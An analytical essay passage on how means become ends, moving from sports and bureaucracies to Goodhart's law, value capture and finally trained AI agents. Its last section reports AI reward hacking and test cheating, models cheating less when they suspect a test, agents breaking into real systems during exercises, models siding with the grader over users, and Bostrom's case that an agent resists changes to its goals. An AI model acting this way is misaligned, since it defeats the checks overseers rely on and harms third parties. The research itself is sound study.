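Tal Ben-Shahar, who taught a popular course on happiness at Harvard, uses the term "arrival fallacy" for the belief that reaching a goal will bring lasting happiness. In *Happier* (2007), he describes winning the Israeli national squash championship at 16 after years of training. He went out to celebrate, but by the end of the night the happiness had gone and he felt empty. People often restate the idea as the stronger claim that reaching a goal never satisfies anyone.

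The stronger claim is false. *Linking Goal Progress and Subjective Well-Being*, a meta-analysis of 108 samples, found that people who were more successful in pursuing their goals had higher well-being, with a corrected correlation of 0.43. That is large for this kind of research, but happy people may also achieve more or judge their achievements more favorably. That objection doesn't apply to the Swedish lottery study, in which winners were still more satisfied more than a decade later.

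The evidence fits Ben-Shahar's own version better. After a wedding or a pay rise, most people's feelings go most of the way back, and even winning several hundred thousand dollars changes the average person's rating by only a fraction of a point. The meta-analysis also found that well-being was more strongly linked to measures of progress towards a goal than to measures of attainment. This may mean that people get more out of approaching a goal than out of having reached it. The difference could also come from how the two were measured, because people's ratings of their own progress depend on their mood in a way that passing or failing an exam does not.

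But it is a fallacy only if people believe it, and in the Texas studies people's forecasts about good events were close to right on average. Perhaps champions expect more because they have given up more to get there.

Sezer's review opens with the tennis player Andre Agassi, who felt empty on becoming world number one. Agassi wrote in his autobiography that he hated tennis and that his father had pushed him into it as a small child. Becoming number one was far from a self-concordant goal for him, so his story is better evidence about goals that other people choose for us than about goals in general. Stories like his also spread because they are surprising, whereas a champion who is still fairly pleased ten years after winning makes a less interesting story.

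Reaching a goal seems to help ordinary athletes. In *Goal Striving Coping and Well Being*, Smith, Ntoumanis and Duda (2011) followed 97 British athletes over a season. Those who attained their goals felt freer, more capable and closer to others, and these feelings went with higher well-being. But these were goals for one season, and a person who reaches one can set another for the next.

### After the Olympics

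An Olympic medal is a better test, because an athlete may have organised a whole life around it and has no obvious next step. Many athletes describe a low mood in the weeks and months after the Games. The swimmer Michael Phelps, who has won more Olympic medals than anyone else, has said he fell into a depression after every Olympics. Karen Howells and Mathijs Lucassen (2018) interviewed a handful of Olympians about these "post-Olympic blues" and attributed much of the trouble to how abruptly their celebrity faded.

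Interviews can show that this happens and what it is like, but not how common it is or whether winning contributes to it. Whether or not they won, all athletes lose the training schedule, the daily company of the team and public attention when the Games end, and many lose their funding. To find out what winning contributes, researchers would have to measure athletes' moods well before the Games and then compare those who narrowly won a medal with those who narrowly missed one. If the winners sank as low as the losers, that would suggest the medal did not protect them, and if they sank lower, reaching the goal might itself be part of the problem.

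This is plausible because the athlete has spent years deciding when to get up, what to eat and which invitations to refuse according to her goal, and she can no longer do so once she reaches it. She may feel everything on the podium that she expected to feel, so that there is no experience gap, and still be miserable by October because she has nothing to train for. Pursuing another medal would help only while she was working towards it.

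## Case studies of organisations and their measures

Organisations usually state their purposes in laws, charters and strategy documents, whereas few athletes write down why they want a medal. An outsider can therefore compare an organisation's stated purposes with what its staff do. This comparison can show that people have lost sight of a purpose, but not what any of them wants for its own sake.

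### Officials and their rules

In 1940 the American sociologist Robert Merton published an essay on why officials in bureaucracies come to treat rules as ends, which he revised for *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957). A large office runs well only if its staff apply the rules reliably. Merton thought officials therefore tend to become more attached to the rules than the work strictly requires, much as an engineer designs a bridge to carry more than the expected load. Some then follow the rules even when doing so defeats the rules' purpose. Merton called this the displacement of goals, in which "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value."

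In a note, Merton described his account as complementary to Allport's functional autonomy. Allport explained how a motive changes within a person, and Merton wanted to know what features of an office encourage the change. Officials who rise by seniority and expect a pension have good reason to be cautious. They also take pride in their routines and resist changes that outsiders impose.

His main example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. Balchen declared in 1927 that he intended to become an American citizen, which required five years' continuous residence. Officials ruled that he had broken his residence by going to Antarctica with Byrd, although he had sailed on an American ship with an American expedition and stayed in an area the United States had some claim to.

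This isn't clear evidence of promotion, although it looks absurd. The naturalisation bureau said it had no authority to treat the base as American soil, because that was an international question. An official who wanted to help Balchen could still have thought that the decision belonged to somebody else, or have feared for his career. Merton took the story from a newspaper report that gives the bureau's reasons but not how any official felt about the rule.

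Keeping to a rule in a case it doesn't fit can also serve a purpose. Officials who make exceptions for famous pilots may soon make them for friends. An official who refuses to make exceptions for that reason still wants the rule as a means, and would give it up for a better safeguard.

### The polio foundation

The sociologist David Sills studied the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, which was about to lose its purpose by achieving it. President Franklin Roosevelt had founded it in 1938 to fight polio. Its volunteers raised money through a campaign called the March of Dimes to pay for patients' care and for research, including Jonas Salk's work on a vaccine. In April 1955 researchers announced that the vaccine worked. In his 1957 study, *The Volunteers*, Sills expected the foundation to find a new purpose rather than close. The next year its leaders announced that it would take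 on birth defects and arthritis. Now called the March of Dimes, it works on the health of mothers and babies.

The foundation was a means of defeating polio, and people kept it going after a vaccine had largely done that. But defeating polio may itself have been a subgoal for people who wanted to protect children from disease. Disbanding their national network of experienced fundraisers would have been wasteful while children were still dying of other causes.

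Sills also found that the volunteers had joined for different reasons. Some had experience of polio in their own families, while others wanted to be good citizens or liked joining things. A woman who had joined to do something useful with her neighbours still had that reason after 1955. The people who work for an organisation may never have wanted the purpose in its charter for its own sake, so they can abandon that purpose without any change in what they want.

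The Townsend movement, which campaigned for old-age pensions in the 1930s, comes closer to being an organisation that people kept going for its own sake. Sheldon Messinger described in 1955 how its leaders, after losing most of their political support, turned to selling vitamins and holding social events. Even so, the leaders may have kept it going for the income, and the members may have stayed for the companionship.

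### Goodhart's law

Organisations often track their progress with a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, warned that a statistical pattern is likely to break down once policymakers try to use it as a means of control. People now use his name for the broader idea that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguished four ways in which this can happen:

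| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The highest scores owe something to luck | A firm hires the applicants with the best test scores, and they are less able than their scores suggested |
| Extremal | The proxy tracks the goal only within the usual range | Staff who work 45 hours a week produce more than those who work 35, so a manager asks for 80 |
| Causal | Someone changes the proxy without changing the goal | A head teacher raises everyone's marks, and nobody has learned any more |
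| Adversarial | Someone with other aims exploits the proxy | Officials pay a reward for dead cobras, and people breed cobras to kill |

(The cobra story comes from colonial India and may not be true.)

The regressional variant of Goodhart's law is the hardest to escape. Suppose a test score is the sum of ability and luck, and the two vary equally among applicants. Someone who scores 20 points above average will then, on average, be only 10 points above average in ability. People who choose the career with the best forecast are disappointed for much the same reason, an effect called the optimizer's curse. A more accurate test would narrow the gap between score and ability, but some gap would remain unless the test were perfect.

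None of these variants requires anyone to care about the measure for itself, any more than Yudkowsky's paid worker cares about car doors. A person who games a measure knows it is only a stand-in and pursues it for the reward. If the officials stopped paying for cobras, the breeder would have no more use for them. He would show promotion only if he kept delivering dead cobras without pay.

Most targets at work carry rewards or penalties, so it is hard to tell whether people pursue a target for its own sake or for the consequences. Government Executive's *When Performance Goals Backfire* (2019) cites the political scientist Christopher Hood's account of performance targets in Britain under Tony Blair, whose government tied them to consequences for individual public servants. People who could suffer for missing a target had a reason to hit it, or appear to, whether or not they valued it.

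### Mistaking the measure for the strategy

Managers can also confuse a measure with what it stands for, without meaning to cheat anyone. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, called this surrogation. A company that wants satisfied customers may measure satisfaction with a survey. A manager who surrogates will judge every decision by its effect on the survey score, even when the score is a poor guide to what customers think.

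In two experiments, Choi and colleagues found less surrogation when pay depended on several measures of a strategy than when it depended on one. Their next paper, *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), reported that people surrogated less if they had chosen the strategy themselves, but that deliberating about the strategy did not reduce surrogation.

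In *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, Akinyele (2019) asked 80 online workers to make decisions as managers of an imaginary company. Those on performance pay surrogated (treated measures of the strategy as the strategy itself) more than those on fixed pay. Whether the company's culture valued control or flexibility made no difference.

Experiments with performance pay can't easily separate surrogation from gaming. Akinyele's participants could earn up to $9 extra, depending partly on their decisions, so some may have followed the measure just for the money. A seminar paper called *Surrogation* avoids this problem. It reports that people surrogated even when their pay didn't depend on the measure, and it supports the idea that surrogating takes less mental effort than keeping the strategy in mind. That fits the earlier argument that people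 with limited memory store a judgement about a subgoal instead of working it out each time.

Even when pay is not involved, surrogation is not necessarily promotion. Choi and colleagues based their predictions on the theory that people faced with a hard question answer an easier one instead. The manager may still want satisfied customers but ask "What will this do to the score?" instead of "Will this satisfy them?" If so, he should lose interest in the score once he believes it no longer tracks satisfaction, whereas a manager who had promoted the score to an end would keep pursuing it.

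If surrogation were only a lapse of attention, though, deliberating about the strategy should have helped, just as a reminder helped people in Hsee's experiment who were earning too many jokes. Perhaps people need to feel responsible for a strategy, not just think about it, before they stop treating the measures as the strategy itself.

### Wells Fargo

The best-known case of a measure displacing a purpose is the American bank Wells Fargo, whose employees opened millions of accounts that customers had not authorised. The bank tracked cross-selling, the sale of more products to existing customers. Its own investigation, quoted in CUSO Magazine's *The Monster Lurking in Your Data* (2021), concluded that a distorted sales culture and aggressive management had pressured employees to sell products that people did not want or need.

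Michael Harris and Bill Tayler, one of the surrogation researchers, analysed the Wells Fargo scandal in *Harvard Business Review* in 2019. They argued that the bank's strategy was to build long-term relationships with customers, and that cross-selling was only supposed to measure how well that strategy was working. Managers came to treat the number as the strategy, and damaged the relationships. Harris and Tayler wrote, "The real source of Wells Fargo's problems was measurement." MIT Sloan Management Review's *Don't Let Metrics Critics Undermine Your Business* replied that blaming measurement lets executives off too lightly, and is like blaming speedometers for drunk driving.

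Surrogation may describe some of the managers, but it doesn't fit an employee who secretly opened an account, because that employee knew the customer hadn't asked for it. Harris and Tayler themselves wrote that employees responded rationally once the bank began tracking cross-sales every day, which means the employees were gaming the measure. Few of them are likely to have kept opening fake accounts after the bank dropped its targets. The published reports don't settle whether any executive came to value the cross-selling figure for itself.

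People study Wells Fargo because its targets ended in scandal. If a thousand companies set similar targets and five committed fraud, business schools would teach the five, and their students might conclude that such targets usually lead to fraud. To estimate the risk, researchers would need to follow companies from the day they adopted a target, including those where nothing much happened. An analyst who knows how a story ended will also find it easy to pick out the moment when people lost sight of the purpose.

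Charities have a similar problem in reverse, because one that closes after meeting its goal attracts little attention, while the March of Dimes survived and became a famous example. Sills's study is more useful than most in this respect because he published his prediction before the foundation announced its new purpose.

### Value capture

People can adopt an organisation's measures as their own. In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes a relative's long European holiday with two friends who wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. The friends refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they had not reached their daily goal. Nguyen doubts they ever decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

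By his definition, value capture begins with a person or group whose values are rich and subtle, or still forming. In their surroundings they encounter a simple, explicit version of those values, usually a number. They are captured when they adopt that version without adapting it and it comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of life. Someone who counts steps for a few months and then asks whether he feels any better has not been captured, because he is still evaluating the measure.

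Some cases of value capture are promotions, in which a subgoal becomes an end. Nguyen has heard many people say that they started wearing a Fitbit to be healthier or happier and found years later that they had forgotten that larger goal. If they keep walking to raise their step count when it hurts their knees, they are pursuing the count after it has stopped serving its purpose. But Nguyen's definition covers other cases. A student who has never worked out what she wants from a law degree may adopt a ranking as her goal from the start, so she had no earlier end for the ranking to serve. The definition also covers an academic who still sincerely wants to find the truth but judges each of his papers by how often others cite it, which is closer to surrogation.

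*Engines of Anxiety* (2016), by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, examines how rankings changed American law schools. Before *U.S. News & World Report* began ranking them, some schools trained corporate lawyers and others served poor communities nearby. Applicants read about each school's mission, visited and talked to people. Once the rankings appeared, most students chose mainly by rank. Schools that kept to an unusual mission fell in the rankings and lost applicants and donations, so most gave it up.

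Nguyen accepts that the schools' administrators were responding to incentives and may have kept their own values. He thinks the students changed more deeply, because most seemed to care about the rankings directly. Espeland and Sauder studied a whole field and not just its scandals, which is an advantage of this evidence. However, they learned about students partly from online discussions, which may attract the applicants who care most about rank. Employers also look at the rankings, so a student who wants a good job has reason to study them closely. It would help to know how many students would still insist on the highest-ranked school if employers stopped looking at rankings.

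Nguyen's other example is the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. The committee behind it published a long report explaining that the ranking was a gross simplification. Governments largely ignored the report and became very keen to move up the ranking, although nobody had attached a concrete reward to it. Their keenness is harder to explain as gaming, unless ministers wanted the prestige.

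### Why capture might harm a person

Nguyen accepts that most of our values come from outside, but he argues that people live better when they adjust their goals in light of experience. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to move up the standard difficulty scale and was miserable. He then began looking for elegant climbs he could do with control, and came home from trips feeling restored. He treats boredom and dread as signs that a goal doesn't suit the person pursuing it.

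An institution's measure can't adapt in this way, because strangers must be able to apply it and get the same answer. Nguyen's example is the hide, an old English unit of land defined as enough to support a family. A hide was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil, so only local people could say how big one was. Distant administrators needed acres, which are the same size everywhere but are a poorer guide to what the land is worth to a family. Nguyen concludes that choosing better measures won't solve the problem, because the rigidity that makes a measure useful to an institution also makes it a bad personal value.

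In his book *The Score* (2026), Nguyen applies the idea to his own career. According to 99% Invisible's *The Score*, he went into philosophy for its large, strange questions but found that his profession judged people by whether they published in highly ranked journals. He began to assume that success meant climbing the rankings, and became bored with work he had loved. His account suggests one way promotion could lead to disappointment. A person who pursues a score for its own sake may drop the activities that made the work enjoyable, then find that the score doesn't make up for losing them. This is only one philosopher's recollection, but researchers could look for the connection it describes.

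The book contrasts such measures with scores in games, which many people find liberating. A player can care intensely about winning for an evening and then put the game away. Nguyen is less sure how people can set aside a professional ranking. Martin (2026) quotes him in *Book Review* as writing, "It's incredibly hard, and I don't have a great answer here."

### Measures that people have reason to share

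People often need a common target to act together. Nguyen gives vaccination rates and carbon emissions as examples. He also describes a campaign to protect the humanities at his university, in which staff settled on targets of 5 per cent more posts and a 20 per cent increase in the representation of people of colour. He would have liked to press for creativity too, but the group had no way to track it over the years. The staff chose these targets themselves and had good reason to endorse them, but what they could measure still limited what they could aim for.

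He therefore recommends what he calls value federalism. Just as some laws are national and others local, people can accept a rigid, shared target for the climate while working out for themselves what they want from exercise or music. This answers the objection about coordination fairly well, if people can keep shared targets from spreading into the rest of their lives.

Consent is a harder issue, because many people buy a Fitbit so that it will change what they care about. Nguyen replies that agreeing to a measure doesn't make it fit the person who agrees. He compares such agreement to accepting a software licence, whose terms people can accept or refuse but not rewrite.

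*The Value of Value Capture* (Ridge, 2021), a response to an earlier version of the argument, describes people who are better off with a value that doesn't fit. Ridge's example is a woman who would ideally drink in moderation but is at high risk of alcoholism. On any given evening, one drink adds so little risk that it seems worth having, but the same reasoning, repeated over years, could ruin her. Ridge thinks she would do better to believe she should never drink, even though this is too simple to be true. He thinks an app that counts her sober days could help her believe it.

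Small risks that add up are not enough to make the habit a mistake when each drink is not. Suppose that each drink is worth 1 to her and brings a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that would do her 5,000 worth of harm. The expected harm from a drink is 0.5, so it is worth having, and a thousand drinks are worth 1,000 with an expected harm of less than 500. The argument also requires something else, for example that each drink makes the next one harder to refuse, or that on each evening she cares too little about later harm. Both are common in addiction, so Ridge's example still works. It is also an unusually safe use of a score, because she can raise the count only by not drinking or by lying to the app.

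## Subgoals pursued as ends in trained machines

Researchers can cut the link between a subgoal and its purpose more easily in a machine than in a bank manager or a law student. When they have done so, they have found machines that kept pursuing subgoals that no longer served any purpose. It is harder to tell whether those machines had come to want the subgoals for their own sake.

### Subgoal stomp

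In his early work *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky called this problem "subgoal stomp", meaning that a subgoal replaces the goal it should serve. The LessWrong wiki's *Subgoal Stomp* describes two ways this can happen.

In one case, the designer gives a machine the right final goal, but a bug makes the machine pursue a subgoal instead. In people, this would be promotion. The wiki's example is a workaholic much like the miser.

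In the other, the designer specifies a subgoal as the goal. A designer who thinks smiles are what matters might tell a machine to maximise the number of smiles, and it might then fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. The AI company Anthropic describes a real, smaller-scale example in which a program learned to play a boat-racing game that rewards players at checkpoints. The program scored more by circling the checkpoints endlessly than by finishing the race, so it never finished. Like the simulated cyclist that rode in circles, it did not start with a different goal and then lose it.

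The wiki's other examples fit less well. In one, a manager pays a bonus for fixing bugs and her staff conspire to create easy ones, but like the cobra breeders, they only want the reward. The wiki also counts human evolution, because curiosity and the desire for status once helped our ancestors reproduce, and we now pursue knowledge and status for their own sake. But nobody started out wanting to spread their genes and then forgot that goal. Evolution had no desire that a subgoal could replace either, since it is not an agent, as the wiki acknowledges.

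The distinction matters to designers because a better specification would have stopped the boat from circling, but a machine with a perfect specification could still, in principle, come to pursue a subgoal as an end.

### Whether an agent would protect its goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave a reason to think that a capable agent would not let this happen. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them in the future, so it has a reason now to prevent them from changing.

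Suppose a machine wants only to calculate a certain number of digits of pi, which is worth 10 to it, and gathers computers as a means. If it keeps this goal, it has a 0.9 chance of success, for an expected value of 9. If it came to want computers for themselves, it might refuse to wear them out on calculations, and the chance would fall to 0.2 and the expected value to 2. By its present standards, the change would be a loss of 7, so it should accept any smaller loss to prevent it.

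Bostrom limited the argument to final goals, since an intelligent agent will routinely revise its subgoals as it learns more. He also listed exceptions. An agent might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal so that others can trust it, or change its goals because others want it to. It might have a final goal of becoming compassionate. It might also delete part of what it wants because storing that part would take more resources than it is ever likely to be worth. This last exception resembles the earlier argument about limited memory, except that here the agent decides to forget after weighing the tradeoff.

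People seem less protective of their final goals. Bostrom's example is someone who doesn't much care for children but decides to have one, expecting to value the child for its own sake. Soares's musician also changes her goals on purpose, but only because she can't practise hard enough while music is just a means. A machine that could put full effort into a means would gain nothing from the same change.

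The wiki goes further than Bostrom and holds that a sufficiently intelligent machine will not allow its goals to change. Even if that is right, the argument applies only to an agent that already has final goals and can foresee a change to them and act against it. A machine at the beginning of training meets none of these conditions. The training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the numbers that determine the machine's behaviour, and this process produces whatever goals it ends up with. If it ends up wanting computers rather than digits, and becomes capable enough to reason as Bostrom describes, it will have a reason to protect its desire for computers. His argument therefore does not assure designers that training will produce the right goal, and it suggests that a wrong one may be hard to correct later.

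### Keys and chests

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that seemed to pursue keys for their own sake, as a miser pursues money. In a video game built for the study, the agent explores mazes containing keys and chests. It picks up any key it comes across, and when it reaches a chest, it uses up one key to open it. It gets a reward for each chest it opens but none for collecting keys.

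The agent was trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. It was then tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, where half the keys were useless. It still made detours to collect all of them before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of its time trying to collect the keys it already held, which the game displays in a corner of the screen, and left chests unopened.

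This behaviour reduced the agent's reward. Suppose a chest is worth 1, the discount factor is 0.9 and the last chest is two steps away. Going straight to it is worth 0.9² = 0.81. If the agent first makes a ten-step detour for a useless key, the chest is worth only 0.9¹² = 0.28.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent stays competent in the new situation but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. They describe the agent's learned goal as "collect as many keys as possible, while sometimes visiting chests". They suggest it may have learned this partly because it succeeds at collecting keys more often than at opening chests.

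But this doesn't show that the agent first pursued keys as a means and later as an end. When keys are scarce, an agent that pursues them for themselves behaves much like one that pursues them to open chests. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) illustrates this with a later version of the game. In a maze with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that pursues both fetches keys slightly too early but still goes on to the chests. It makes long, wasteful detours only when there are 10 keys and 3 chests. Training with few keys therefore does little to teach an agent the difference between the two goals. The agent may have pursued keys as an end from the start, and nothing in training corrected this.

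The agent also had no chance to learn from the test mazes. In the earlier example, the waypoint's stale value fell after that agent had walked to an empty goal a few times, and more training with surplus keys might have corrected this agent too. A human miser, by contrast, may have had decades to notice that he has enough.

Other experiments suggest that more varied training can help a lot. In a game called CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues always put a coin at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end anyway. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. However, designers can vary only the features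 they think to vary.

### What a path through a maze can show

Saying that the agent "wanted" to reach the end of the level is a guess based on its behaviour, since it might have been heading for the wall there. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got that far, so it seemed to be following a rule of moving right.

The program also had a second part, which guided the first part's training by estimating how much reward to expect. Its estimates were highest when the agent was at the wall. The two parts had learned different stand-ins for the coin, so the program as a whole may not have had a single goal.

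Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test of whether an agent is pursuing any goal at all. Take the path it followed, τ, and ask how probable that path would be under each of two hypotheses. One is that the agent was pursuing some reward, R, and the other is that it was running through some fixed routine, d:

p_agent(τ) = Σ P(τ | R) × P(R)

p_routine(τ) = Σ P(τ | d) × P(d)

If an agent earns little reward but its behaviour is more likely to have come from a goal-directed agent than from one without a goal, it is competently pursuing the wrong goal. In a test on a small grid, where each square was a possible goal, a path that led to the goal's former location had a probability above 0.999 of coming from a goal-directed agent. The probability was about 0.07 for a policy that had memorised its moves and got stuck when it started from a different square.

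The calculation separates goals from blind routines, much as outcome devaluation separates goals from habits in rats. But it doesn't show whether a goal is final or instrumental, because an agent takes the same path to a square whether it goes there as a means or as an end. The calculation also quickly becomes unmanageable outside small worlds like this one.

### Cheating to pass

Developers now train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, to carry out long tasks as agents. They use automated checks to decide which attempts earn a reward. For example, a coding task may come with tests that the program has to pass. Passing the tests is a proxy for writing a good program, and finding a way to pass without writing one is called reward hacking.

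In an experiment published in November 2025, Anthropic researchers told a model about ways to cheat and then trained it on real coding tasks from Claude's development. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the model's results on every test of wider misconduct got sharply worse when it learned to cheat, although nobody had trained it to misbehave in those ways. The Decoder reports that it began to consider harmful goals and cooperate with imagined wrongdoers. If training had strengthened only the tricks that worked, only its coding behavior should have changed. The model had learned something more general, which might have been a desire for reward or a habit of acting like the sort of character who cheats.

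Cheating is common outside such experiments too. The UK's AI Security Institute found it in every one of its capability evaluations, as it reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a comparison of 20 models on 25 scenarios. These figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and from a news report, Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*:

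| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The individual figures are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1 per cent, has a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8. But the differences between the top and bottom of the table are far too large to be noise, and Google's models alone range from 8 to 63 per cent. Training with automated checks evidently doesn't have to produce an agent that cheats often.

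Gray Swan's measure includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent told to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. The people who gave the instruction presumably wanted space so that everyone could keep working. The agent did what they asked but defeated that purpose, though it may not have cared about free space for its own sake.

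A low score may also reflect how a model behaves when it suspects it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a tentative experiment that added one line to a task, telling the model that it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it.

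### What happens when cheating stops paying

If an agent cheats only in order to pass, it should stop when cheating no longer leads to a pass. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. Most of the cheating therefore depended on the instructions. However, a model whose goal was to obey and one whose goal was to pass would both have had reason to stop, so the drop doesn't show which goal the models had.

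Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, came closer to separating cheating from passing. In 17 experiments, 20,111 agents running on six models could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the instructions said that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Among those that then saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated.

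Vaid then changed only the label on the cheat. Nearly every agent copied a cheat marked as accepted, but most also copied one marked as rejected. An agent whose only goal was to get its work accepted should have avoided a method that had just failed. Cheating may seem to have become an end for these agents, much as a rat may seem to love its lever when it keeps pressing for food it doesn't want.

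Imitation is a simpler explanation, because language models are very good at continuing whatever pattern they are given. The cheating did carry over to some extent to a new problem with an empty record. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record. But an agent that has learned that cheats get accepted has good reason to try another, so these agents could still have been cheating as a means.

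### Finishing the exercise regardless

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were doing security exercises that required them to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. Their instructions said that they had no internet access, but they did, because somebody had set up the exercises incorrectly.

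Anthropic identified two faults, recklessness and biased reasoning. A reckless model was willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task, and a model with biased reasoning interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. The most worrying model, Claude Mythos 5, kept describing its surroundings as a simulation. Other copies of the model were much more likely to recognise that the system was real when Anthropic showed them the same outputs one at a time, without the rest of the record.

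Researchers also reran Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident, adding clearer signs that the network was real. The model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but generally continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a later simulation of the incident, it took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time.

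Anthropic wanted the exercise solved as a means of measuring what a model could do, and solving it stopped being useful once real systems were at risk, but for the model it was the assignment. Merton's officials also followed a rule when doing so defeated its purpose. In both cases, the behaviour alone doesn't establish what the officials or the model wanted for its own sake. Anthropic found no sign that the model had any goal beyond the assigned task. The task didn't override everything else either, since Claude Opus 4.7 attacked its target much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

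Anthropic first reported that the models apparently attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. It later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. Social psychologists reached a similar view about asking students why they study.

A report by the independent evaluator METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), examines a separate incident in which a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test. It found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the automatic scorer worked, and that some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. They appear to have put a subgoal ahead of the goal it served, though they may have been trying to help one another pass.

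### Whether trained agents seek reward

The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that a machine trained with rewards will not necessarily pursue reward. In his account, reward is a signal that the training algorithm uses to strengthen whatever computations came before it. An agent rewarded for opening a chest becomes more likely to repeat what it did just before the reward. It may end up pursuing chests, keys or the right-hand side of the screen, and it need not have any concept of reward.

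The keys-and-chests agent fits this picture well, since it competently collected keys at the expense of its reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2026) also accept that a model can reliably earn reward without thinking about it. But language models, unlike that agent, are trained on a great deal of text about how people train language models, so they can form beliefs about the grader, the automated process that scores their work, and act on those beliefs. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on such beliefs.

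Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other copy's documents implied the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

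| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version followed the grader in both cases, even when the leadership supposedly wanted the task finished. In 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader over users or developers also rose during training. Its preference changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities, such as users and developers, against each other. Training another model to cheat had a similar effect. The average shift in its behaviour towards whatever the grader supposedly liked grew from 33 to 86 percentage points.

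The method works much like outcome devaluation in rats, since a model that only repeated reinforced actions would have carried on as before. This is good evidence that the late version was using its beliefs about the grader, and so that training can, but does not always, produce what Turner's argument describes.

The late version already broke the promise about 87 per cent of the time before it saw any documents. The documents therefore made it keep promises once it believed that honesty would be rewarded, rather than making it more willing to break them for a reward. Some models can also recognise such a conflict as a test and side with the user because they think an evaluator wants them to, which makes a reward-seeking model look loyal.

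The effect may not be general either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3 and did not find it. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after this kind of training. The study was a course project and covered only one family of models, but it is a reason not to assume that every model trained on automated checks comes to seek reward.

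A model that clearly seeks the grader's approval may pursue it only as a means to something else. OpenAI explains in its account of the study that a model could pursue approval for its own sake or to protect another aim, for instance by avoiding changes to its goals. The experiment cannot distinguish these cases because both kinds of model do what they predict the grader will like.

The same method might separate them with different documents. Researchers could lead a model to believe that the grader still scores its work, but that training is over, nobody will ever read the scores and nothing depends on them. A model that had wanted approval in order to avoid modification would no longer have that reason to seek it. If a model believed the documents and still sacrificed other things for a high score, including on new kinds of task, it would be behaving as if the score were an end. To show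 that it had once wanted the score as a means, researchers would also need evidence from earlier versions of the model.

### Where the comparison with people ends

Promotion has a clear counterpart in machines. An agent can pursue a subgoal even when it no longer helps, and researchers can save copies of the agent from each stage of training to see when that began, which they can't do with a person. But current experiments mostly lack evidence that the agent once valued the subgoal only for what it led to.

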